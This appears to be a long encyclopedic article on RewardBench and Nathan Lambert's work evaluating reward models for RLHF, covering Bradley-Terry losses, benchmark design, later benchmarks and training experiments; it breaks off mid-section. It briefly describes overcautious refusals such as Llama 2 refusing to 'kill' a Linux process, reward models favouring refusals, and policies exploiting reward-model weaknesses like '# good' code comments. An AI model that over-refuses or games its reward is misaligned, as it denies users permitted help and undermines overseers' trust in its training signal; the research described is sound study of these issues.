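# RewardBench and Nathan Lambert's research on evaluating reward models

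## Reward models and Lambert's case for testing them

RewardBench is a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers while developers train it on human feedback. Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in March 2024. It was the first benchmark for reward models, and RewardBench 2 followed in June 2025.

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that OpenAI singled out as crucial to the first ChatGPT. Developers start with a language model that has learned from a large amount of web text to predict what comes next, and that does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares such a model with a finished assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George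 W. Bush, then rambles on about internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Ai2's Tülu 3 405B, the finished assistant, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The difference between the two kinds of model comes from post-training, which includes RLHF.

### RLHF in three steps

Before RLHF starts, developers train the model on example conversations so that it learns to answer questions. Then they collect comparisons by having the model write two or more answers to a prompt and asking people which is better. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI project that became the template for later work, labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Most teams reduce these judgments to pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, and discard how strong the preference was.

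Developers then fit a reward model to those pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers tend to train on the data only once, because a second pass can cause overfitting.

Finally, developers train the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm that made RLHF popular is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It trains the policy on answers the policy has just written, limits how far each update can move it, and uses an extra model to estimate the score a partly written answer will get. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers also subtract a penalty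 from it when the policy drifts too far from a frozen copy of its starting point.

A reward model can also improve answers with no further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

### From preferences to numbers

The link between scores and preferences comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If a reward model gives the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$ to two answers to the prompt $x$, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

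$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimizing this loss over all the pairs:

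$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the answer with the score of 2, and 1.31 if the labeler chose the other one. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Accuracy is cruder than the loss because it ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a reward model that scores a pair 2.00 to 1.99 gets the same credit as one that scores it 2 to −5. The policy's training depends on both the size and the direction of the gap.

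Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. A reward is still there, implicitly, in the finished policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the trained policy gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model from which training began, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, leaving only their log ratios to compare. Suppose training raised the log-probability of answer A from −45 to −40, and that of answer B from −32 to −30. A's log ratio is 5 and B's is 2,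 so A has the higher implicit reward, even though the policy is still much more likely to write B. Calculating the implicit reward requires both models, which makes a DPO model clumsy to use as a reward model in practice.

Another kind is the generative reward model, also called LLM-as-a-judge, a language model that reads the prompt and the answers and writes a verdict or a rating. These judges are now common. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell, Lambert (2026) notes that reinforcement learning relies heavily on them wherever no automatic check can determine whether an answer is right.

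### How developers checked reward models before 2024

Researchers held back part of the preference data and counted how often the reward model agreed with the labels. But annotators disagree with each other, which limits accuracy to a maximum of 60 to 70% on common test sets, according to *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced RewardBench. These test sets include Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries.

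Suppose that on every item seven people in ten prefer answer A, and that the test set records the choice of one person picked at random. A reward model that always sides with the majority will score about 70%, and no other strategy does better. A model that scores 68% may be close to perfect, or it may have a real fault that lowers its score by two points, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

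Newer preference datasets (UltraFeedback, UltraInteract and Nectar) came without test sets, so developers used the test sets of older datasets. These comparisons were unfair because, as Lambert and colleagues point out, reward models such as UltraRM-13b had trained on the training portions of the older datasets, while the Starling models had not.

A few researchers had examined reward models more closely. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that reward rose strongly with the length of the answer, and Lingfeng Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of contrasting instructions to catch inconsistent scores. But each study covered a single failing, so a developer training a general-purpose assistant still had little evidence for choosing between two reward models.

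### Lambert's two papers of 2023

According to the profile *Nathan Lambert* at MATS, a research training programme, Lambert earned a doctorate in machine learning and robotics at Berkeley, helped build an RLHF team at the AI company Hugging Face and then led post-training at Ai2. He now runs Trillium Labs, a post-training non-profit that he mentions in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026).

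In the autumn of 2023, before RewardBench, he co-wrote two papers that explain why he wanted a test of this kind. (Readers who look them up should know that both print the loss above with the chosen and rejected scores swapped. Minimizing that version would teach a reward model to favor the rejected answer.)

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) challenges the idea that preferences can be turned into a reward. Reinforcement learning developed around control problems, such as moving a machine with the least energy, where the reward has a fixed meaning and a best solution exists. Neither is true of human preferences. The paper traces the idea of measuring what is good from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham to modern decision theory, and lists ten premises that RLHF adopted. It calls four of them assumptions, meaning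 that they have a theoretical literature behind them. One of these is that anyone's preferences can be quantified. The other six are presumptions, which reflect common practice in the field.

The presumptions look like the weaker of the two groups. One is that a single reward model can represent many people by pooling their comparisons. Another is that changes in preferences across time and context do no harm, though a labeler's earlier judgments may well affect later ones, and the screen layout can sway a choice. A third is that a reward model's only preferences are those in its training data, but it starts as a language model and may already have biases of its own.

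The paper also reports serious replies to this critique. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions can be described as maximizing a numerical utility, which gives a designer some justification for writing preferences down as a number. Combining several people's preferences is harder, because Kenneth Arrow showed that no rule for merging people's rankings can satisfy every reasonable fairness condition at once. John Harsanyi got around this by assuming that one person's gain can be weighed against another's. This is probably the best available answer to the critique, but RLHF as most teams practice it can't make much use of it, because weighing gains requires information about how much each person cares, and teams discard that information when they reduce judgments to chosen and rejected.

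Jan Leike and colleagues, whom Lambert, Gilbert and Zick quote, had replied more practically in 2018 that the method is neutral between ethical outlooks if it gets enough feedback. More feedback does reduce random error. But when people really are split 70/30, it only makes the estimate of that split more precise, and someone still has to decide how to account for the 30%'s views.

Lambert and his coauthors' conclusions about testing hold up even if one rejects their philosophy and firmly believes that utility can be measured. Agreement with held-out data can't expose a conflict among the annotators, because the held-out labels contain the same conflict. They therefore ask for controlled examples in which one text is clearly better, sorted into categories such as reasoning and factuality. They also want researchers to compare the scores of harmful and neutral texts, and to look for odd strings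 with unexpectedly high or low scores that a policy could exploit.

The other paper, *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), applies to RLHF a problem Lambert knew from robotics. A robot that learns a model of its surroundings can get better at predicting what will happen next without getting better at its task. Lambert, Roberto Calandra (one of his doctoral advisers) and two others had described this problem in 2020 and called it objective mismatch. In RLHF, progress on one of three targets doesn't guarantee progress on the others. Developers train the reward model to agree with labelers, train the policy to score higher on the reward model, and then evaluate the result on something else, such as exam questions or ratings of its chat.

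Lambert and Calandra go through the connections in pairs:

- Between reward model and policy, the danger is over-optimization. The policy picks up phrases that score well and help nobody. A reward model on which scores climb easily is not necessarily a good one, and teams that spend extra compute looking for a smooth climb make the mismatch more likely.
- Between reward model and evaluation, they note that held-out accuracy tends to top out at 60 to 75% (a slightly wider range than the later RewardBench paper gives) and that nobody has established how much of the shortfall is avoidable.
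- Between policy and evaluation, they see the smallest cause of trouble but the easiest place to spot it. One can plot reward against benchmark results during training and see whether they rise together.

Their best-known example of the mismatch is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, as though the process were alive. Overcautious instructions to labelers could have produced the same refusal, so the example doesn't show which connection failed. This position paper contains no experiment that measures the mismatch.

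Lambert and Calandra also provide decent evidence against their own argument. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that over-optimization follows predictable patterns with both PPO and best-of-N sampling, and others reduced it by combining several reward models. If developers know roughly when higher scores stop reflecting better quality, they can stop before that point. Lambert and Calandra concede that ChatGPT's success suggests the objective was "effective enough", mismatched or not. This evidence weakens their claim that the benefits of RLHF will go unrealized until someone solves the problem, but it doesn't help a team choose between five candidate reward models before spending money on training. DPO removes one of the gaps by combining reward model and policy, but developers still have to choose preference data and evaluations, and each part becomes harder to study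 alone.

### The two aims of RewardBench

In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argued that reward models still mattered. This was early 2024, when DPO was spreading and many developers were ready to forget about them. A reward model is unusually easy to audit, because a researcher can give it any two texts and see which scores higher, without worrying about how to word a prompt. Lambert tested a public one on a sentence about walking the dog, adding a word at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. The complete sentence, which ended in a question, scored 1.298, below the 2.377 for a version that lacked only the last word and the question mark. One sentence proves little, and reward models learn from whole answers rather than fragments. Still, people were using this sort of signal to train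 assistants, and Lambert could find only about ten public reward models that he could run.

RewardBench was meant to show which reward models are useful and which values are embedded in them. Pyatkin, Miranda and colleagues, in Ai2's announcement *RewardBench*, encouraged researchers to use the leaderboard to inform their decisions about training language models. That advice is sound only if reward models with high ranks tend to produce better policies. There was no evidence of this yet when the paper came out, as the experiments to compare its rankings with results from best-of-N sampling and PPO were still running. The aim of finding out which values are embedded in reward models, which Lambert and colleagues set out in the paper itself, does not depend on that link. If a reward model scores refusals above helpful answers to harmless questions, that is worth knowing whatever happens in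 later training.

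## RewardBench: accuracy on fixed pairs of answers

RewardBench contains 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Reward models are scored on accuracy, so random guessing earns 50%. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs in which a person can check why one answer is better, such as when the other has a bug or a wrong fact. In principle, a good reward model can get all of these pairs right, which was not possible on the older test sets.

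Most of the prompts and answers came from existing evaluations of chatbots and coding models, which the team reorganized into four sections:

| Section | Items | Sources | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval, MT Bench | A strong model's answer and a clearly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT Bench, LLMBar | Two answers of similar polish, one of which misses the point |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, Ai2's own refusal data | A refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal |
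| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack (984 coding items), PRM800K (447 math items) | A correct solution and a faulty one |

The Chat items are easy by design. In 100 of them, the chosen answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Chat Hard is much more difficult because 319 of its items come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a dataset meant to fool language models acting as judges. For example, in LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, the rejected answer is a good reply to a similar but different prompt. Many of the coding pairs differ by only one or two tokens (words or pieces of words).

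A fifth section, Prior Sets, holds about 17,200 comparisons from the older preference datasets. It counts for half as much as each of the others because its labels are noisy and its tasks are poorly defined.

### How the score adds up

Within most sections every item has the same weight. In Reasoning, the 447 math items together count as much as the 984 coding items. The final score is then a weighted average of the sections. For ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leading model in the 2024 paper, it works out as

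$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

Without Prior Sets, the same model gets 90.8. Published figures for it vary accordingly, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 90.4. Including Prior Sets can also change the leaderboard order. With them, RM-Mistral-7B scores 79.3 and StableLM 2 12B Chat 77.4, but without them StableLM is ahead, 81.0 to 79.8.

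RewardBench weights its four main sections equally, but Chat has a quarter as many items as Reasoning. Each Chat item therefore counts about four times as much as a Reasoning item, even though most reward models score highest on Chat.

### What the first tests found

Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models for the paper, ranging from 400 million to 70 billion parameters. Newer models have since overtaken the best of them, so the ranking is outdated, but the failures are still worth knowing about.

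Starling-RM-34B got 91.9% on MT Bench Hard, which has 37 pairs of answers with fairly close ratings, but only 31.3% on the 134 trick pairs in Neighbor. A reward model that couldn't tell the answers apart would have scored about 50%, so something in the wrong answers, probably their polish, raised their scores. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored only 69.8 overall but got 83.6% on the Neighbor pairs.

Results on Safety fell into three patterns:

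- Starling-RM-34B was balanced. On XSTest it scored the refusal higher for 97.4% of the harmful requests, and the helpful answer higher for 93.6% of the harmless requests that contain alarming words.
- Qwen1.5-14B-Chat favored refusing too much. It got 93.0% on dangerous requests but only 41.6% on the harmless ones.
- UltraRM-13b favored complying too much, with 18.0% on dangerous requests and 94.8% on harmless ones.

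These subset scores are much more useful than the Safety average. Refusal is the right answer for 490 of the 740 items, so a reward model that always favored refusing would average 66%, and one that always favored complying would average 34%. The average therefore penalizes always refusing about half as much as always complying, and nothing justifies that difference.

Small changes to the training data can shift this behavior. Two versions of the chat model Zephyr 7B, which differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, scored 74.3 and 61.0 on Safety. Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals.

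DPO models did badly on Prior Sets. Tülu 2 DPO 70B scored 52.8 there and the Qwen chat models scored between 41 and 43, while the leading classifiers (reward models that output a score directly) got between 71 and 75. Some of those classifiers had trained on data from the same collections, but Starling-RM-34B had not and still got 71.4. Lambert and colleagues did not determine why the DPO models scored lower.

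### Saturation, leaked prompts and GPT-4

RewardBench no longer separates the best reward models. In the 2026 table that Wu, Zhang and colleagues compiled, the top two models, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, score 95.1 and 95.0. That gap is too small to justify choosing one over the other, since it amounts to about two Chat Hard items if the four main sections count equally.

Some prompts have also leaked into training data. Skywork's developers removed 4,957 preference pairs from their reward models' training set because the prompts overlapped with RewardBench's. Such leaks can spread because developers reuse each other's data. INF-ORM's training set, for example, is derived from Skywork's. But the leak probably explains little of the rise in scores, since an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained after the cleanup still scores 93.1.

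Another objection is that the pairs favor reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. This is plausible, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer in 100 Chat items, and the labels for another 105 items in Chat and Chat Hard come from GPT-4's MT Bench ratings. Together these items make up almost 14% of the score when Prior Sets is excluded. But people verified the pairs, nearly every strong reward model does well on Chat anyway, and GPT-4 wrote the *rejected* answer in 47 of the LLMBar items. Any such bias therefore can't account for much of the difference between today's leading models.

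A more serious problem is that a reward model can pick the right answer for the wrong reason. Three later benchmarks check for this by changing the comparison, while reusing RewardBench's items or prompts from many of the same datasets.

### RM-Bench: style against substance

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object to pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's. A reward model can choose the better answer in such a pair based on the strong model's style, without evaluating whether the content is correct.

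In RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes both answers, except for the harmful ones, which need an uncensored model. In the chat, math and coding items, the rejected answer contains an error. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are Easy, because the correct answer has the more elaborate style, three are Normal, because the styles match, and three are Hard, because the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

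One of their examples is a sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave it 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but the model still gave it 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66.

The best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy, with 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Style alone was enough to lower its Hard score below the 50% expected by chance. Its Normal score is also unimpressive, since the answers in each Normal pair share a style and differ only in content.

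Averages have risen a lot since then. Wu, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 88.2%, compared with the earlier 70.1%, for a generative reward model that reasons step by step before giving its verdict. Their table also shows that rankings can depend on the benchmark. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores higher than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on RewardBench (95.1 to 93.7) but much lower on RM-Bench (73.8 to 82.6).

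A higher Hard score also doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model is better at judging correctness. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, which scored 42.4% on Hard. They estimated how each training pair affected the Easy, Normal and Hard results, reweighted the pairs and trained again. Hard rose to 56.6%, but Easy fell by 14 points and Normal slipped from 70.6% to 69.1%. The new model relies less on style, as intended, but it's no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the styles match. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on Hard and 57.5% on Easy in the original tests, which suggests that it had the opposite bias and favored plain answers.

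### reWordBench: the same items in other words

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench's items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes are mild, such as paraphrases, typos or extra spaces around punctuation. Others are designed to mislead the reward model, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct code and "# good" after every line of the faulty code.

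Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark. In every math item, the chosen answer puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected answer puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model could get full marks on math from the formatting alone. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in the case they highlight. That is still well above chance, so the model wasn't relying only on the format.

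All ten of the top reward models tested became less accurate, whether they were classifiers or generative. The most accurate classifier on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Not every drop shows a serious flaw, since automatic paraphrases can alter the meaning and few users will write "# bad" in their code. But training pushes a policy toward whatever raises its score, so the policy can exploit a weakness that users never trigger.

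Their remedy was to train on paraphrases. If $s$ is the human rating of an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of that answer, training minimizes

$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

The first term pulls the score towards the rating. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase, and $\alpha$ sets the size of that penalty. On Chat Hard, this method raised accuracy on the altered items from 54.1% to 57.7% but lowered it on the original items from 70.6% to 66.4%. The average loss of accuracy when items were altered fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. A developer who used RewardBench alone would have chosen the less robust model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same test to compare training methods on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

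### M-RewardBench: the same items in 23 languages

RewardBench is in English. For *M-RewardBench* (2024), Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, including Lambert, used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 RewardBench items into 23 languages, and people then checked the translations. The team also added a task on choosing the better of two translations.

Generative reward models lost 3% on average compared with English, while classifiers and DPO models lost more than 8%. Some of the largest drops were in chat, where the classifier URM-Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 21 points. Translation errors cause part of the loss, since scores improved with better translations. But they can't explain the difference between model types, because all the models were tested on the same text.

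Reward models ranked in mostly the same order in other languages as in English, with a correlation of 0.92 between English scores and the multilingual average. RewardBench is therefore a decent guide to which reward model will do better in other languages, but not to how well it will do. Tests with translated prompts also can't show whether speakers of those languages would want different answers.

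### Values and individual preferences

RewardBench's other aim was to find out which values reward models contain. Its Safety section does some of this, but because one answer in each pair is verifiably better, the benchmark measures little about how reward models judge questions on which reasonable people differ.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading models from the RewardBench leaderboard, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. This confirmed the pattern from an earlier study of two reward models from the same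 developer, trained on the same preference data, in which the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to variations of "Love".

The difference is real but moderate. On average, the ten top-scoring words of the Llama-based models still included more about relationships than about achievement. One-word answers are also very different from the paragraphs that reward models usually score.

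To find the source of the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at first and then narrowed. Roughly 100,000 preference pairs brought the Llama and Gemma versions close together but did not close the gap between either of them and a version built on Qwen. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their unusual training method may have preserved it. These results are direct evidence against an assumption that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick listed in 2023, that a reward model's only preferences are those in its training data.

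Reward models with higher RewardBench scores sometimes show less social bias, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026). Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one that reverses it. Among 24 models with RewardBench scores, the higher-scoring ones were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The correlations for race and religion reflect differences between families of base models. Within a family, models with higher RewardBench scores did no better on race or religion.

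Averages can hide these biases. Converted to percentages, the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 show that it favored the sentence that reverses the stereotype in about 57% of the race pairs and 36% of the gender pairs. Over all pairs, the figure is 49%, which looks neutral. Measured bias also depends on the test. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B showed almost no gender bias on a test that swaps pronouns, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes in the sentence pairs of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. Some results also changed when they reworded the prompt, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that the biases are uneven.

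Both audits treat a reward model as having one set of values for everybody. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) test whether a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular person. They built 2,830 pairs of answers to real users' questions, and each question came with a list of points the user cared about. For each pair, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%.

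That number is hard to interpret. By default the reward models were given no information about the user, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from something else in the answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal wishes overlap with what most people want, which seems right. But their human raters also gave the rejected answers somewhat lower marks for general quality (4.30 against 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness in one subject area), and a reward model could use that difference without any information about the user. The best judge had also written the answers, which may have given it an advantage.

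In follow-up tests, adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. When a second model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often passed the original level. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the user's actual list. Reward models seem to apply one person's criteria quite well when they don't have to infer them.

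## Training experiments: whether a high score predicts a better model

The direct way to check a reward model benchmark is to train policies with several reward models and see whether the higher-scoring ones produce better policies. Frick, Li and colleagues did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) and found that, among leading reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies.

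They took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each one to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The reward model's top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer picked at random from its ranking the rejected one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine resulting models with each other and with unmodified Llama models.

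Athene-RM-70B produced the best policy, with an Arena score of 1216. The original Llama scored 1178, so the trained version should win about 55% of votes against it. Training with four of the nine reward models did not improve Llama. One of these four was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate model in the original RM-Bench tests.

Nine is a small number, and the reward models' scores were close together to begin with. The four weakest policies finished within four points of each other, while each Arena score has a margin of error of about ten points, so their order is mostly noise. This is good evidence that RewardBench could no longer rank the leaders, but weak evidence that a higher score actually does harm. (Four of the paper's authors had also worked on Athene, whose reward models came first and second, but the voters didn't know which model they were rating.)

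Frick and colleagues built their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from 16,038 Arena votes and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Accuracy on the votes best predicted how the nine policies performed, with a correlation that reached 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) likewise argues for leaderboards designed to find shortcomings instead of averaging scores. But Frick and colleagues compared a dozen metrics in a dozen domains with the same nine outcomes, so some of the correlation is probably due to chance.

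Two other studies from 2024 had less negative results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with varying shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as a proxy for true human preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy quality for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

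Hamish Ivison, Lambert and others reported in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) that reward models with different accuracy scores did similarly well in PPO training. This result left open whether a harder benchmark would detect differences that matter.

### RewardBench 2

Ai2 replied with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), on which Lambert is the last author. It keeps the original idea of answers that are verifiably right or wrong but replaces the recycled prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and Malik and colleagues found no overlap between the prompts and twenty common evaluations. PPE, by contrast, takes its checkable questions from existing tests such as MATH, which developers also use to evaluate the finished policy.

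| Domain | Items | What the reward model should score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without false details |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | The answer that properly declines a request |
| Focus | 495 | The answer to the question asked, not to a slightly different one |
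| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer, with little preference among them |

Outside the Ties subset, each item has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct answer above all three. Random guessing earns 25%. A reward model that wins 90% of individual comparisons would get only about 73% of these items right if its mistakes were independent. Wen and colleagues had found that accuracy predicts the policy's quality better when each prompt has more answers, which supports this design.

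Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether all seven colors score higher than every wrong answer. The rest depends on whether the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the best wrong answer is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose "red" gets 4.0, "violet" gets 3.5, the other colors fall in between, and the best wrong answer gets 1.0. The right answers differ by at most 0.5 and are at least 2.5 above the wrong ones, so the reward model passes both parts. If "violet" gets 1.5 instead, the model fails the second part, because "violet" is 2.5 below "red" but only 0.5 above the best wrong answer. A policy trained on those scores would learn a stronger preference for "red" over "violet" than for "violet" over a wrong answer.

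The final score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties item counts almost five times as much as a Focus item. Malik and colleagues describe each Safety item as having one answer that declines and three that comply. If that holds throughout, a reward model that always scores refusals highest would get a perfect Safety score, though it would have lost points on the original benchmark.

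Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the top score, 84.1, in the revised paper, which ICLR 2026 lists as *RewardEval*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 as a judge. The new benchmark also separates models that the saturated original could not. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B were 0.1 points apart on the original but score 76.5 and 72.5 on the new one. Precise instruction following is the hardest domain, and neither of those two models scores above 42% on it.

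Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models. Eight of the best eighteen were trained on the data twice, although the usual advice is to stop after one pass. The starting model also mattered a lot. With the same preference data, a reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and one built on the Instruct version scored 72.8.

### Best-of-N sampling and PPO give different answers

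Malik and colleagues first tested whether these scores predict how well a reward model works in use. They had Tülu 3 8B SFT, an early-stage version of Ai2's assistant, write 16 answers to each question from seven evaluations. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

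The 0.87 is a strong result, but it may overstate how much the benchmark can help someone sampling from a strong model. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many right that the reward models had little to choose between.

For the second test, the researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Before this training, the Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations.

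| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, made deliberately bad with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

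The lowest-scoring reward model in the first row, at 49.8, raised the policy from 54.1 to 60.2. The highest-scoring one of all, at 72.9, raised it only to 54.5. A developer who chose the higher-scoring model for training would have gained 0.4 points instead of 6.1. In best-of-16 sampling the order was reversed, with the responses selected using the higher-scoring model averaging 56.4, compared with 48.0 for the other.

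Across all 17 runs, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result, but most of it comes from the single reward model that scored 6.1. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.21, and within the first row it is slightly negative. The benchmark can help a developer avoid a terrible reward model, but above a score of about 50, it was almost no help in predicting which one would train this policy best.

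Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last two rows to a mismatch with the policy, either because the reward model was built on a different model or because it was trained on different prompts. The first kind of mismatch is surprisingly subtle, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their post-training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model rather than download the reward model itself.

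This finding may not hold generally, because it comes from only one mismatched starting model and one policy. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, training Llama with a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family raised its score by 26 Arena points, though the experiment used DPO, where the reward model only has to label pairs of answers in advance.

The original RewardBench has the same problem with PPO. On these 17 reward models, its scores correlate at 0.97 with those of RewardBench 2. Three deliberately bad models raise that correlation, because any sensible benchmark will put them last, but the other 14 still give about 0.90. So the two benchmarks mostly agree about Ai2's own reward models, and changing the prompts did not solve the problem. Malik and colleagues found weaker agreement on other developers' models, possibly because those developers had tuned them to the original benchmark.

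### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

What drives PPO and similar algorithms is how far an answer's score is from the policy's average, so training has little to work with when a reward model gives almost the same score to everything the policy tends to write. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this with the reward variance:

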